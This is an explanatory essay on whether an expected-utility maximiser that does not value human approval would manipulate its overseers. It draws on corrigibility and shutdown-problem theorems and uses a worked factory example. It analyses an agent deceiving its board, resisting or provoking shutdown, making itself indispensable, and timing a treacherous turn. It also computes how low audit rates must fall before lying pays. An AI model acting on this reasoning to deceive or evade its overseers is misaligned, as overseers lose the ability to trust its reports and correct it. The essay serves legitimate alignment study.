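# Would an expected-utility maximiser that does not value human approval manipulate it when that is cheap?

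## The agent, its overseers and what counts as manipulating approval

An expected-utility maximiser is an idealised decision-maker. It scores every possible outcome by how much it values it, then picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Economists have modelled rational choice this way since the 1940s, and AI safety researchers use the same model to work out what a capable artificial agent would do.

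The overseers of an expected-utility maximiser are the people in charge of it. They can fund it, change its goals or switch it off, so their approval, meaning a favourable verdict on the agent or its plans, decides much of what it can do next. The question is whether an agent that does not value approval for its own sake would still deceive its overseers, or corrupt their judgement in some other way, to get their approval, at least when it would give up little by doing so.

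An agent can be wholly indifferent to approval and still depend on it completely. A prisoner who despises the parole board, for example, may still rehearse for the hearing. In everyday experience, people who do not care what others think of them tend to be blunt, and flattery seems more typical of those who care too much. But people who are indifferent to approval can usually manage without it, so their bluntness may not carry over to an agent that needs it.

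### Expected utility and a factory

An agent's utility function is the rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a capable agent might come to have one. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A theorem from the foundations of economics shows more generally that an agent either behaves as if it maximised expected utility or leaves itself open to pointless losses of this kind. Omohundro inferred that self-improving machines would remove their inconsistencies and come closer to maximising expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), was more guarded, because an agent that expects to meet nobody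 clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. It is therefore an open question whether real systems fit the model. The question about manipulation concerns an agent that does.

Take an agent that runs a factory. Its utility function counts the parts the factory makes and nothing else, so that a thousand parts are worth a thousand units of utility. It reports to a board of directors, which reviews the factory every quarter and either approves another quarter's production or suspends it. Say the board has approved, and the agent must choose between two schedules. The steady schedule yields 900 parts for certain. The fast one yields 1,200 parts if the machines hold up, which has a probability of 0.8, and 300 if a machine breaks. The expected utility of the fast schedule is

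0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 300 = 1,020,

and the agent picks it. It needs no taste for speed or for risk to do so. The average is higher, and the average is all that counts.

In the week before the review, if approval would lead to, say, 1,000 parts and suspension to none, and the board approves with probability *p*, the agent expects 1,000*p* parts. Each extra percentage point of approval probability is therefore worth ten parts to the agent, even though its utility function has no term for approval.

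Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it helps to bring about something else. Bostrom's main example is survival. Human beings mostly want to stay alive as an end in itself. A designer could build an artificial agent that gives its own survival no final value, and under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still act to survive, because it can usually do more for its goal if it is still around to pursue it. The agent needs no urge to survive. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which few people have a drive to do but most do anyway, to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. The board's approval likewise has only instrumental value for the factory agent.

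### Two things missing from the utility function

"The agent does not value approval" has to be defined by comparing outcomes, because only comparisons between outcomes are meaningful on a utility scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every preference unchanged, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the standard definition of an agent that accepts correction. Zero therefore has no special significance on the scale, and the definition cannot be that the agent assigns approval a utility of zero.

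Describe each outcome by three entries: *n*, the number of parts made; *a*, which is 1 if the board approves and 0 if it does not; and *m*, which is 1 if the agent manipulated the board and 0 if it did not. The agent lacks an approval term when

U(*n*, 1, *m*) = U(*n*, 0, *m*) for every *n* and *m*.

With everything else fixed, the agent's utility is the same whether or not the board approves. In practice, other things change too, because approval normally lets the factory make a thousand parts. To separate approval from this effect, suppose the board votes for suspension, but the order is lost in the post and the factory makes its thousand parts anyway. An agent with no approval term in its utility function values this outcome exactly as much as a thousand parts made with the board's approval.

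A second equation describes an agent that has no objection to manipulation as a means:

U(*n*, *a*, 1) = U(*n*, *a*, 0) for every *n* and *a*.

Such an agent values a thousand parts the same whether they result from a forged safety certificate or a real one.

These are separate omissions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Consider an agent with the utility function *n* − 5,000*m*. It has no approval term. It also treats manipulating the board as being as bad as losing 5,000 parts, five times what the factory makes in a quarter. This agent wants approval for what approval brings, just as the plain parts-counter does, and it will work hard and argue its case before the board. It will not lie to save one quarter's production. So from the bare fact that an agent sets no final value on approval, nothing follows about whether it would manipulate anyone. The argument needs both omissions.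 Lacking an approval term means that the agent's whole interest in the verdict is instrumental, and lacking any objection to the means leaves it free to pursue that interest by whatever route yields the most parts. (Designers could also put the objection outside the utility function, as a fixed rule about which actions the agent may consider.)

A designer who writes the goal down as a quantity of something is fairly likely to leave out both approval and honesty. Bostrom remarks that a social alien species might well share the human concern with reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about it intrinsically, "not even to the slightest degree". His examples are machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips. He thinks such goals would be easier to build in than anything resembling human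 values. None of them includes approval or honesty, and neither does "as many parts as possible", so a designer could leave both out without deciding to.

Most artificial agents may not be like this, because developers can train a system to value honesty or to value approval itself, though valuing approval raises its own problems. The factory agent is a case in which any manipulation can come only from the usefulness of approval.

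### Telling manipulation from other influence

Nearly everything the factory agent does influences the board, whether it makes good parts or forges accounts. Only influence like the forgery is in question here, but philosophers have found the boundary of manipulation hard to draw. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most of the proposed definitions into three rough families.

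The first family of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a pure example if it worked as well as people imagine. Read strictly, the definition excludes most ordinary manipulation. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, still deliberates, but badly. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes even graphic pictures of the effects of smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

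The second family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on something of little relevance. The model case is Iago, who works on Othello's suspicions as much as on his beliefs. These definitions cover many cases, but not nagging or peer pressure, which can work even when the target is under no illusion.

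This leads to the third family, in which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early example from medical ethics, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it.

In 2025 Noggle proposed the Mistake Account, which is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. It defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, which is one that goes against the chooser's own better judgement, as when a parent gives in to a child's repeated requests for a phone. Philosophers dispute whether all manipulative pressure works through akrasia. The account still fits overseers well, because a board's contribution to running a factory is its judgement, and an induced mistake undermines that contribution. The account also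 leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, which helps because the issue here is what an agent would do, not how much to blame it.

With the Mistake Account in hand, the agent's ways of getting a favourable verdict come apart fairly cleanly.

In *honest persuasion*, the agent shows the board its order book and argues that a suspension would lose the factory its largest customer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), describes rational persuasion as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. If the directors change their minds because of such evidence, they have not made a mistake.

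The agent can gain approval by doing good work, which changes the facts the board judges. Defects fall, the directors notice, and they approve. Anyone who sets up a board hopes the agent will take this route, and an agent that cares only about parts may take it readily.

*Deception.* The agent reports that defects fell when they did not. Akbulut and colleagues class deception, the deliberate production of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation, as does *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Manipulation also includes flattering the chairman, stirring up an exaggerated fear of a competitor, or scheduling the vote for the end of a ten-hour meeting, when the directors are too tired to stand by their own views.

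*Threats.* Suppose the agent announces that it will wreck the machines if the board suspends production. The directors may understand their position perfectly and have excellent reasons to give in. This is coercion rather than manipulation, because it changes the directors' options without impairing their judgement. Carroll and colleagues point out that a coercer relies on the victim choosing rationally. The doctor who would be "upset" falls somewhere between coercion and manipulation, and any definition will have trouble classifying that case.

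*Physical interference.* The agent cuts the cable to the main switch. The board's verdict doesn't change, but it no longer has any effect. Soares and colleagues list disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button and building new agents without a button alongside psychological manipulation as options for a sufficiently capable agent. For the parts-counter, these are all substitutes. A utility function that doesn't penalise lying to the board probably doesn't penalise cutting cables either, and which option the agent would choose depends on the resources each requires and how likely each is to work.

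Most manipulation of a board would need secrecy to succeed, but secrecy is better left out of the definition of manipulation. Some writers would include it, and Carroll and colleagues lean that way. They argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample in nagging, which no one fails to notice.

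An overseer can also be manipulated into reaching the right verdict. Suppose the agent forges a safety certificate for a factory that is in fact safe, and the board approves it, as it would have done after an honest inspection. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone subverts another person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may or may not follow. The directors' approval was warranted, but they based it on forged evidence. If they rely on the same certificate next year and the factory is no longer safe, nothing in their procedure will catch the error.

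Philosophers disagree about whether the mistake has to be a mistake in fact or only in the manipulator's eyes. The manipulator's view is the natural one for a question about incentives, because an agent chooses by its own forecasts. If it passes on a faulty sensor reading that it takes to be accurate, it has misinformed the board without manipulating it. The philosopher Michael Klenk goes further and treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without regard to whether the method shows them any reasons. That describes the parts-counter very well, but it is too broad to tell us when the agent manipulates. An agent with no objection to manipulation picks *every* message for its effect on the verdict, so on Klenk's view even its full and accurate reports would be manipulative. The Mistake Account can distinguish those reports from manipulative ones because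 it looks at how the influence works on the board.

### Three hard cases

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will capture everything people call manipulation. One of them, Anne Barnhill, suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. Her advice is sensible when the agent tells no lies.

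**The true but selective report.** The agent has removed the safety guards from its presses to speed them up. Its quarterly report states, truthfully, that output rose by 12 per cent, costs fell and nobody was injured. The directors wrongly conclude that the factory is running as it did before, only better. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, mentioning some recent crashes is enough to keep someone off an aeroplane. In both cases the listener reasonably infers something false, which is sufficient for manipulation on the Mistake Account. If the agent does disclose the missing guards, in a footnote on page 212, the directors may hold no false belief. The fault is then that their attention has been drawn elsewhere, which the trickery definitions also cover.

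Every report is selective and so has some unavoidable influence on its reader, but this does not justify deliberately steering the reader. A surgeon, for example, must quote either a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, or at least put one of them first, and patients respond differently to the two. The encyclopedia uses the example of a crowded underground train, where a passenger on the way to a job interview cannot help bumping into people but is not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

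The philosopher Alan Strudler offers a more usable test, on which an influence is manipulative if it has its effect only because the target is unaware of how it works. Applied here, the test is whether the board would still approve if the directors learned what the agent left out and why. They would if it had left out the canteen menu, but not if it had left out the guards. The test is rough, and it assumes the directors know what they want from a factory. When overseers are still deciding on their goals, new information can change those goals, and it becomes much less clear which verdict is the uncorrupted one.

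**Becoming indispensable.** Over several years the agent lets the manuals go out of date, replaces standard machines with ones that only it can operate, and runs down the stock of spare parts. A suspension would now bankrupt the company. The directors know this and approve every quarter. They are making no mistake, for suspension really would be ruinous, so the Mistake Account finds no manipulation in their verdict. (It may find some further back, if the agent hid what it was doing while the dependence grew.)

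Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ran into this case while formalising what it means for people to keep control of an AI system. They first required the agent to obey shutdown requests and to ensure that its overseer is "vigilant", meaning that the overseer requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. An agent could meet both conditions and still avoid shutdown indefinitely by making itself indispensable. They therefore added a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the agent down never leave the overseer below a neutral level of expected utility. This condition concerns the state of the world rather than beliefs, because making oneself indispensable is closer to coercion than to trickery in that it removes the acceptable alternatives. It can also be hard to distinguish from good work, since any excellent employee is hard to lose. The agent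 is open to the charge of manipulation because it made shutdown worse, whereas good work would have made continuation better.

In the model Soares and colleagues use, an agent can take actions that are worse for its main goal but reduce the chance that the programmers will press its shutdown button. Deceiving the programmers can fit this pattern, but so can making extra effort to ensure that a new subordinate agent will accept correction, when that effort helps convince the programmers that the agent that made it will accept correction too. They conclude that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An overseer therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the payoffs alone.

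The agent installs an expensive emergency stop at the factory and invites the directors to try it. It works, so they correctly believe that the factory has a working emergency stop. If the agent disconnects it after they leave, this is simple deception. The case is harder if the stop stays connected but the agent installed it only to win trust. The directors may then also believe that the agent cares about safety, and so no longer inspect the parts of the factory they cannot easily see. This second belief is false, and the agent foresaw that they would form it. Whether installing the stop counts as manipulation depends on which of the two beliefs we judge it by.

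Such an agent could make the second belief true. Bostrom observes that an agent whose goals are visible to others may have reason to change them, for instance by making it a final goal to keep its commitments and letting potential partners verify the change. An agent that did this would win trust by becoming trustworthy and would mislead no one, even though its initial motive was purely instrumental.

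### Where the question comes from

The modern discussion began with machines that resist being switched off. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro asked the audience to consider a robot built only to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will act to prevent that. His examples of what it might do included breaking into other machines, copying itself and stealing resources. He later condensed the argument into a sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, so his claim allows for exceptions.

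Bostrom's 2012 paper generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Its remark about reputation amounts to an early description of an agent whose utility function has no term for human approval.

*User manipulation*, a short, undated encyclopedia-style entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explicitly takes the step from resisting the off switch to influencing the person beside it. The entry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human being's. It argues that if anything such a system wants involves steps that interact with its programmers or users, then by default it has an instrumental incentive to "optimize the programmers/users" along the way. One of its two examples is a system that wants to improve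 itself and therefore wants its programmers not to interfere. The other is a system that faithfully carries out instructions. It will forecast more success if it receives easier instructions, so it has a reason, unrelated to shutdown, to steer people towards asking for less. Similarly, a factory agent whose goal was to meet the board's targets, whatever they were, would have a reason to persuade the board to lower them.

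Three years after Bostrom's paper, Soares and colleagues gave the opposite kind of agent a name and a definition. A *corrigible* agent tolerates or assists outside correction, and in particular meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
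4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any agent it builds must be corrigible as well.

They claimed that most possible utility functions would give an agent incentives to violate the second condition. They studied the problem using expected-utility maximisers with a shutdown button, a deliberately simple model in which pressing the button represents every kind of correction. The board's power to suspend the factory plays the same role as the button.

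The non-manipulation condition concerns what an agent *attempts*, so it is partly a condition on intentions, as Carey and Everitt noted. This is not a serious problem for an expected-utility maximiser, which chooses how to influence people by forecasting the results, but the condition is hard to check in a system whose inner workings nobody can read. Their own definition therefore refers only to behaviour and its consequences, which makes it easier to test, but they acknowledge that it permits some manipulation. An agent could satisfy it while manipulating a person's mood, preferences, or instructions on matters other than shutdown, provided that it did enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its overseer into granting it more computing power.

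## When manipulating approval pays

An agent that neither values approval nor objects to manipulation will choose between a plain report and a slanted one by comparing their expected utilities. Soares and colleagues made this comparison for their shutdown button, and the same calculation applies to any overseers whose verdict the agent can influence. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees what they did and acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary goal. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down. Its first action can change both how well the ordinary goal goes and how likely the programmers are to press the button.

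At the factory, the first action is the agent's report to the board. An unpressed button corresponds to approval, and a pressed button to suspension.

### Deriving the condition

The comparison needs five numbers, all of them the agent's own estimates:

- *q* is the chance of approval after a plain report.
- *δ* is the extra chance of approval that slanting the report adds.
- *V* is the utility the agent gets if it reports plainly and the board approves.
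- *k* is the cost of slanting, which reduces that utility to *V* − *k*.
- *S* is the utility the agent gets if the board suspends the factory.

The plain report has an expected utility of

*qV* + (1 − *q*)*S*,

and the slanted report has an expected utility of

(*q* + *δ*)(*V* − *k*) + (1 − *q* − *δ*)*S*.

Subtracting the plain report's figure from the slanted report's leaves *δ*(*V* − *S*) − (*q* + *δ*)*k*. Slanting therefore wins exactly when

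*δ*(*V* − *S*) > (*q* + *δ*)*k*.

The left side is the added chance of approval times the utility at stake, which is the difference approval makes to the agent's goal. The right side is the expected cost. It includes the factor *q* + *δ* because the cost is lost output, and a suspended factory has no output to lose. If the agent had to pay regardless of the board's decision, for instance by hiring a forger in advance, the right side would be *k*.

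Soares and colleagues state their Theorem 1 as a threshold on *S*. For any action that sets back the agent's ordinary goal but makes the programmers less likely to press the button, there is some value of shutdown low enough that the agent prefers this action to its default. In the notation above, the threshold is *V* − (*q* + *δ*)*k*/*δ*. The theorem holds however much the action sets back the goal and however little it lowers the chance of a press, because the designer of the example can always make shutdown worse. If an agent's *S* is already fixed, we have to put numbers into the inequality to tell whether it prefers the action. The theorem also assumes that such an action is available to the agent, which depends on the agent's abilities and on how easily its overseers are misled.

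As Soares and colleagues warn, the formula does not define manipulation, because honest actions can also satisfy it and manipulative ones may require no sacrifice. For example, a misleading report may be quicker to write than an accurate one, making *k* zero or negative. The agent then has even more reason to slant the report, though its choice doesn't look like a sacrifice made to win approval.

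### The slanted report

To keep the arithmetic simple, let a full quarter's output be worth 100 and a suspended quarter 0. A plain report has an 80 per cent chance of approval, so the agent expects 80. A slanted report, which plays down the missing safety guards, takes staff off the production line and costs 1 unit of output. It raises the chance of approval to 90 per cent, and the agent expects

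0.9 × 99 = 89.1.

The agent slants the report because the gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 exceeds the expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, leaving it 9.1 better off.

The agent would prefer the slanted report until slanting used up 10/0.9, or about 11.1, units of output. "Cheap" therefore means using less than about a ninth of the output at stake, which is well above a trivial amount. The figure depends on how likely the board is to approve a plain report. If that chance were only 10 per cent and slanting raised it to 20 per cent, the agent would give up as much as half its output for the same ten-point gain, because it expects to lose most of that output anyway.

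Suppose instead that the cost stays at 1 but an auditor may expose the slanted report, in which case the board suspends the factory for the quarter. If the chance of exposure is *d*, the agent expects 89.1 × (1 − *d*), which falls to 80 when *d* is about 10 per cent. If *d* is lower than that, the agent slants the report, knowing it may be caught.

These results hold even if suspension is not disastrous for the agent. With these numbers, Theorem 1's threshold is 91, so an agent that kept 90 units of utility through a suspension would still prefer the slanted report by a small margin.

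### When the agent wants to be stopped

Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If shutting down is worth more to the agent than carrying on, it has a reason to pay for a *higher* chance that the programmers will press the button. Suppose the factory's designers, worried that the agent will resist suspension, credit it with 120 units of utility for every quarter in which it stops cleanly. A plain report is now worth

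0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104.

An alarming report, which exaggerates the wear on the machines, costs 1 unit of output and cuts the chance of approval to 60 per cent. It is worth

0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 120 = 107.4,

so the agent frightens the board into suspending it. False reports may be the least of the trouble. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wants the button pressed and can't reach it might do deliberate harm, because programmers press shutdown buttons when they see harm. An agent like this could start a fire at the factory.

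The two theorems leave a range of values for suspension in which the agent reports plainly. Given a choice among the plain, slanted and alarming reports, it picks the plain one whenever suspension is worth between 91 and 103 units to it. Outside that range, it tries to influence the board one way or the other. The range narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating, as Soares and colleagues note. If each misleading report lowers its utility by a tenth of a unit instead of a whole one, the plain report wins only when suspension is worth between 99.1 and 100.3. A designer who wants to remove the incentive to manipulate by adjusting the value of suspension therefore has to set it within a range that shrinks as the agent gets better at misleading people. Utility indifference is an attempt to set that value exactly.

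### Competition from honest work

Even when slanting loses the agent little utility, an honest option may be better for it. Theorem 1 compares a manipulative action with only one default, but an expected-utility maximiser picks the best of all its options.

Suppose the agent can put the safety guards back on the presses. The repair uses 5 units of output, five times as much as slanting the report, but a plain report on the repaired factory has a 95 per cent chance of approval. The agent can then expect 0.95 × 95 = 90.25 units, more than the 89.1 it could expect from slanting. It chooses the repair and the plain report because they yield more expected output, not because it values honesty.

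But the agent could also put the guards back and slant the report on some other matter. Slanting the report would reduce the utility it gets if approved by a further 1, to 94, but raise the chance of approval to 97 per cent. Its expected utility would then be 0.97 × 94 = 91.18, the highest of all the options.

| What the agent does | Output if approved | Chance of approval | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
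| Plain report | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Slanted report | 99 | 90% | 89.1 |
| Repair and plain report | 95 | 95% | 90.25 |
| Repair and slanted report | 94 | 97% | 91.18 |

Honest work replaces manipulation only if the agent can't do both. If it can, the same condition applies, but the gain from manipulation is measured against doing the honest work alone. Slanting now raises the chance of approval by 2 percentage points. With 95 at stake, that is an expected gain of 1.9 against an expected loss of 0.97, so the agent still slants.

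The repair still makes a large difference, because it leaves the board with little doubt for a slanted report to remove. The agent would now give up at most just under 2 units to slant the report, down from 11.1, and the chance of exposure needed to deter it falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. An auditor who catches one slanted report in fifty would not deter the agent without the repair, but once the repair is available, that auditor is enough to make repairing and reporting honestly the best of the agent's four options. Overseers who reliably reward real improvements can therefore use much weaker checks on what the agent tells them, at least if the agent can make the improvements without giving up too much.

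### No stake, or no doubt

The left side of the condition can also be zero in two ways. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 paper, illustrates both with a casino.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a game in which a red box and a blue box each contain $100, and a coin decides which one the gambler gets. The casino offers to raise the chance of the red box from 50 to 75 per cent in exchange for taking $10 out of the blue one. The guide gives the new expected value as $97.50, so the gambler should refuse. When two outcomes are worth the same, an agent should give up nothing to change their probabilities. The factory agent would be in this position in a quarter with no steel, because it would make nothing whether the board approved or not. It would not give up a single unit to influence the verdict. If it could slant the report without giving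 anything up, it would be indifferent between the two reports, and the theory would not predict which it would choose.

The other exception is when slanting a report cannot raise the probability of approval. An agent that is certain of approval gains nothing by slanting, and one that is nearly certain gains little. If a plain report has a 99 per cent chance of approval, slanting can add at most one percentage point, which is worth at most 1 unit out of 100. Slanting also gains nothing when refusal is certain, as when the board has decided to close the factory and will not read the report. These cases are not much help to the overseers, since a board that approves everything gets plain reports only by ignoring what they contain.

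### Getting caught, and coming back next quarter

The factory agent faces the board every quarter, and a board that has caught it once may not trust it again. Suppose the agent gives each unit of output 0.9 times the weight of a unit produced one quarter earlier. If it always reports plainly and a refusal sets it back only one quarter, its future is worth 80/(1 − 0.9) = 800.

Suppose exposure has lasting effects, so that the board suspends the factory for the quarter and afterwards approves the agent's plain reports only 60 per cent of the time. A single slanted report still gains 9.1 units if it succeeds, but exposure now loses the agent about 269, so it stops slanting once the chance of exposure passes 3.4 per cent. If exposure closes the factory for good, the threshold falls to 1.1 per cent. A more patient agent, with a weight of 0.99 per quarter, stops at about 0.1 per cent. So patience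 makes the agent more honest when honest failure does it little harm and exposure is ruinous.

This depends on the gap between the two penalties. If every suspension is permanent, whether the board orders it because of poor results or because of a forged report, an agent that is caught loses no more than it would have lost if it had reported honestly and been refused. The chance of exposure needed to deter the agent goes back up to about 11 per cent, and extra patience barely moves it. Patience does increase the most the agent would give up to slant one report, because each verdict now decides every later quarter as well as the current one. With a weight of 0.9, that maximum rises from 11.1 units to nearly 40. A board that closes the factory after every disappointment therefore loses most of its power to deter lying.

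Economists have studied the same trade-off between people. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows that someone whose motives are uncertain benefits from becoming credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. It also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation. For the agent, an obvious occasion is the last review before the board's authority expires. It then has no future approval to protect, so deterring it again takes a 10 per cent chance of exposure, rather than 1.1 per cent. Soares and colleagues mention an extreme version, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn": an agent pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to escape correction, and then pursues its own. Years of accurate reports could therefore come from an agent that values accuracy or from one that is waiting for such an opportunity.

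Reputation restrains an agent only to the extent that its record reflects what it did. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online seller of refurbished phones who knows which phones are bad and deals with each buyer only once. The seller's public honesty score rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad, falls when the platform detects a lie, and stays the same when a lie goes undetected. Suppose the seller lies about half of the bad phones and the platform detects 30 per cent of the lies. For every hundred bad phones, the record then contains 50 honest descriptions and 15 lies. The score settles at 77 per cent, although the seller is honest about only half of the bad phones.

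Arcaklioglu and Eksin found that this gap is the entire source of the seller's profit from managing its reputation. With their default settings, in which 30 per cent of phones are good and the platform detects 30 per cent of lies, the best strategy makes a sale in about 42 per cent of periods when buyers take the score at face value, but in 30 per cent when buyers know the detection rate and correct for it. These results hold in the limit where the score adjusts slowly. There, alternating between building up trust and exploiting it earns no more than holding the score at one well-chosen level. Alternating is more profitable when demand is seasonal, and a seller who is about to leave the market can make a one-off gain by running its score down.

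A board should assume it has caught only some of the agent's lies, but that alone would not make the agent honest. When buyers correct the score, the seller does best by being either always honest or always deceptive, and it chooses deception if buyers lose less from a bad phone than they gain from a good one. Unlike these buyers, a board will still be there next quarter to punish any lies it discovers.

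An agent facing endless reviews might prefer to get rid of them. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considered an agent that earns a steady reward and faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown in every period, and calculated how much reward it would give up, once, to remove that threat for ever. If the agent weights each period at 0.99 of the one before and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each time, it will give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth of reward. With a weight of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it will give up only about 3.7. Saklakov had a violent takeover in mind, but the calculation also applies to persuading a board to abolish its quarterly review. It assumes that the attempt always succeeds, and a realistic chance of failure would lower both figures, perhaps by a lot.

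### Thornley's three theorems

All of these results concern agents that maximise expected utility, which a real system may not do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes weaker assumptions. Its agents have beliefs and preferences, but their preferences need not come from a utility function. Each agent faces a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Thornley's term "button manipulation" includes promises, threats and physical obstruction as well as misleading arguments.

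His First Theorem links what the agent prefers to what it does. If it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof needs six assumptions:

- *Option Set Independence:* the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
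- *Backward Induction:* the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its present actions by what it predicts it would do or get next.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:* the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:* moving probability from one prospect to another makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between the two.
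- *Transitivity:* if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Better Chances:* the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B to a lower one.

In outline, the proof is that trying to prevent the button from being pressed shifts probability from the pressed outcome to the unpressed one. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome must prefer that shift, and by the indifference assumptions it doesn't mind how the shift comes about. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the counterpart of the equation U(*n*, *a*, 1) = U(*n*, *a*, 0) for the factory agent, which values a thousand parts equally however it obtained the approval. In the theorem, the agent's choice also affects only the probability of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by influencing the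 button. This matches the factory example with *k* set to zero, where any positive stake and any added chance of approval are enough to make the agent prefer manipulation.

A useful agent will very often have a preference about the button, according to the Second Theorem, which assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. An agent with complete preferences can compare any two prospects, so if it prefers neither, it is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer for a given running time. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It prefers three facts in a long run to two in a long run, so it must also prefer them to three in a short run.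 Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a definite preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and the zero-stake case arises only by coincidence.

Manipulation usually takes time and resources, however, and Thornley's Third Theorem responds to the hope that this would keep a useful agent away from the button. It keeps the three assumptions of the Second Theorem and adds *Pareto Indifference*, the assumption that the agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown comes. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for more later.

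Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather discover no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none then. Anyone who wants facts would want it to be at least that patient. Suppose too that the agent is indifferent between spending a step switched on but discovering nothing and spending it switched off. Then it prefers discovering nothing now, surviving, and discovering 101 facts to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. Since patience is also part of what makes an agent useful, Thornley concludes that designers face a trade-off between usefulness and the ability to shut the agent down. In the general case, the theorem shows that the agent is willing to give something up either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, but doesn't establish which.

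The theorem shows how much an agent would give up to influence its overseers. Whether that is enough depends on the overseers and their safeguards, as it did in the theorem of Soares and colleagues. Thornley accepts this when he discusses building impatient agents, which would be safe only if people can ensure that interference requires more than the agent would give up. At the factory, where reviews are repeated, patience raises the value of a good reputation as well as the value of survival. It can therefore make an agent less willing to lie, if exposure would harm it more than an honest refusal would. Thornley's example weighs 50 facts now against survival and leaves out what happens to an agent whose attempt fails.

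Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. Some are hard to give up: an agent without Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. He proposes giving up Completeness. Giving up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the most natural idea, since it means making the agent dislike interfering, but Thornley doubts that training could provide real assurance of that dislike. An agent trained not to block the button might have learned only to avoid blocking, and might still use misleading arguments or build a decoy button.

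### When the request itself is evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorems leave out the important possibility that an agent's preferences change when it is asked to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thornley's agent compares being on with being off before anyone has asked it anything, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down.

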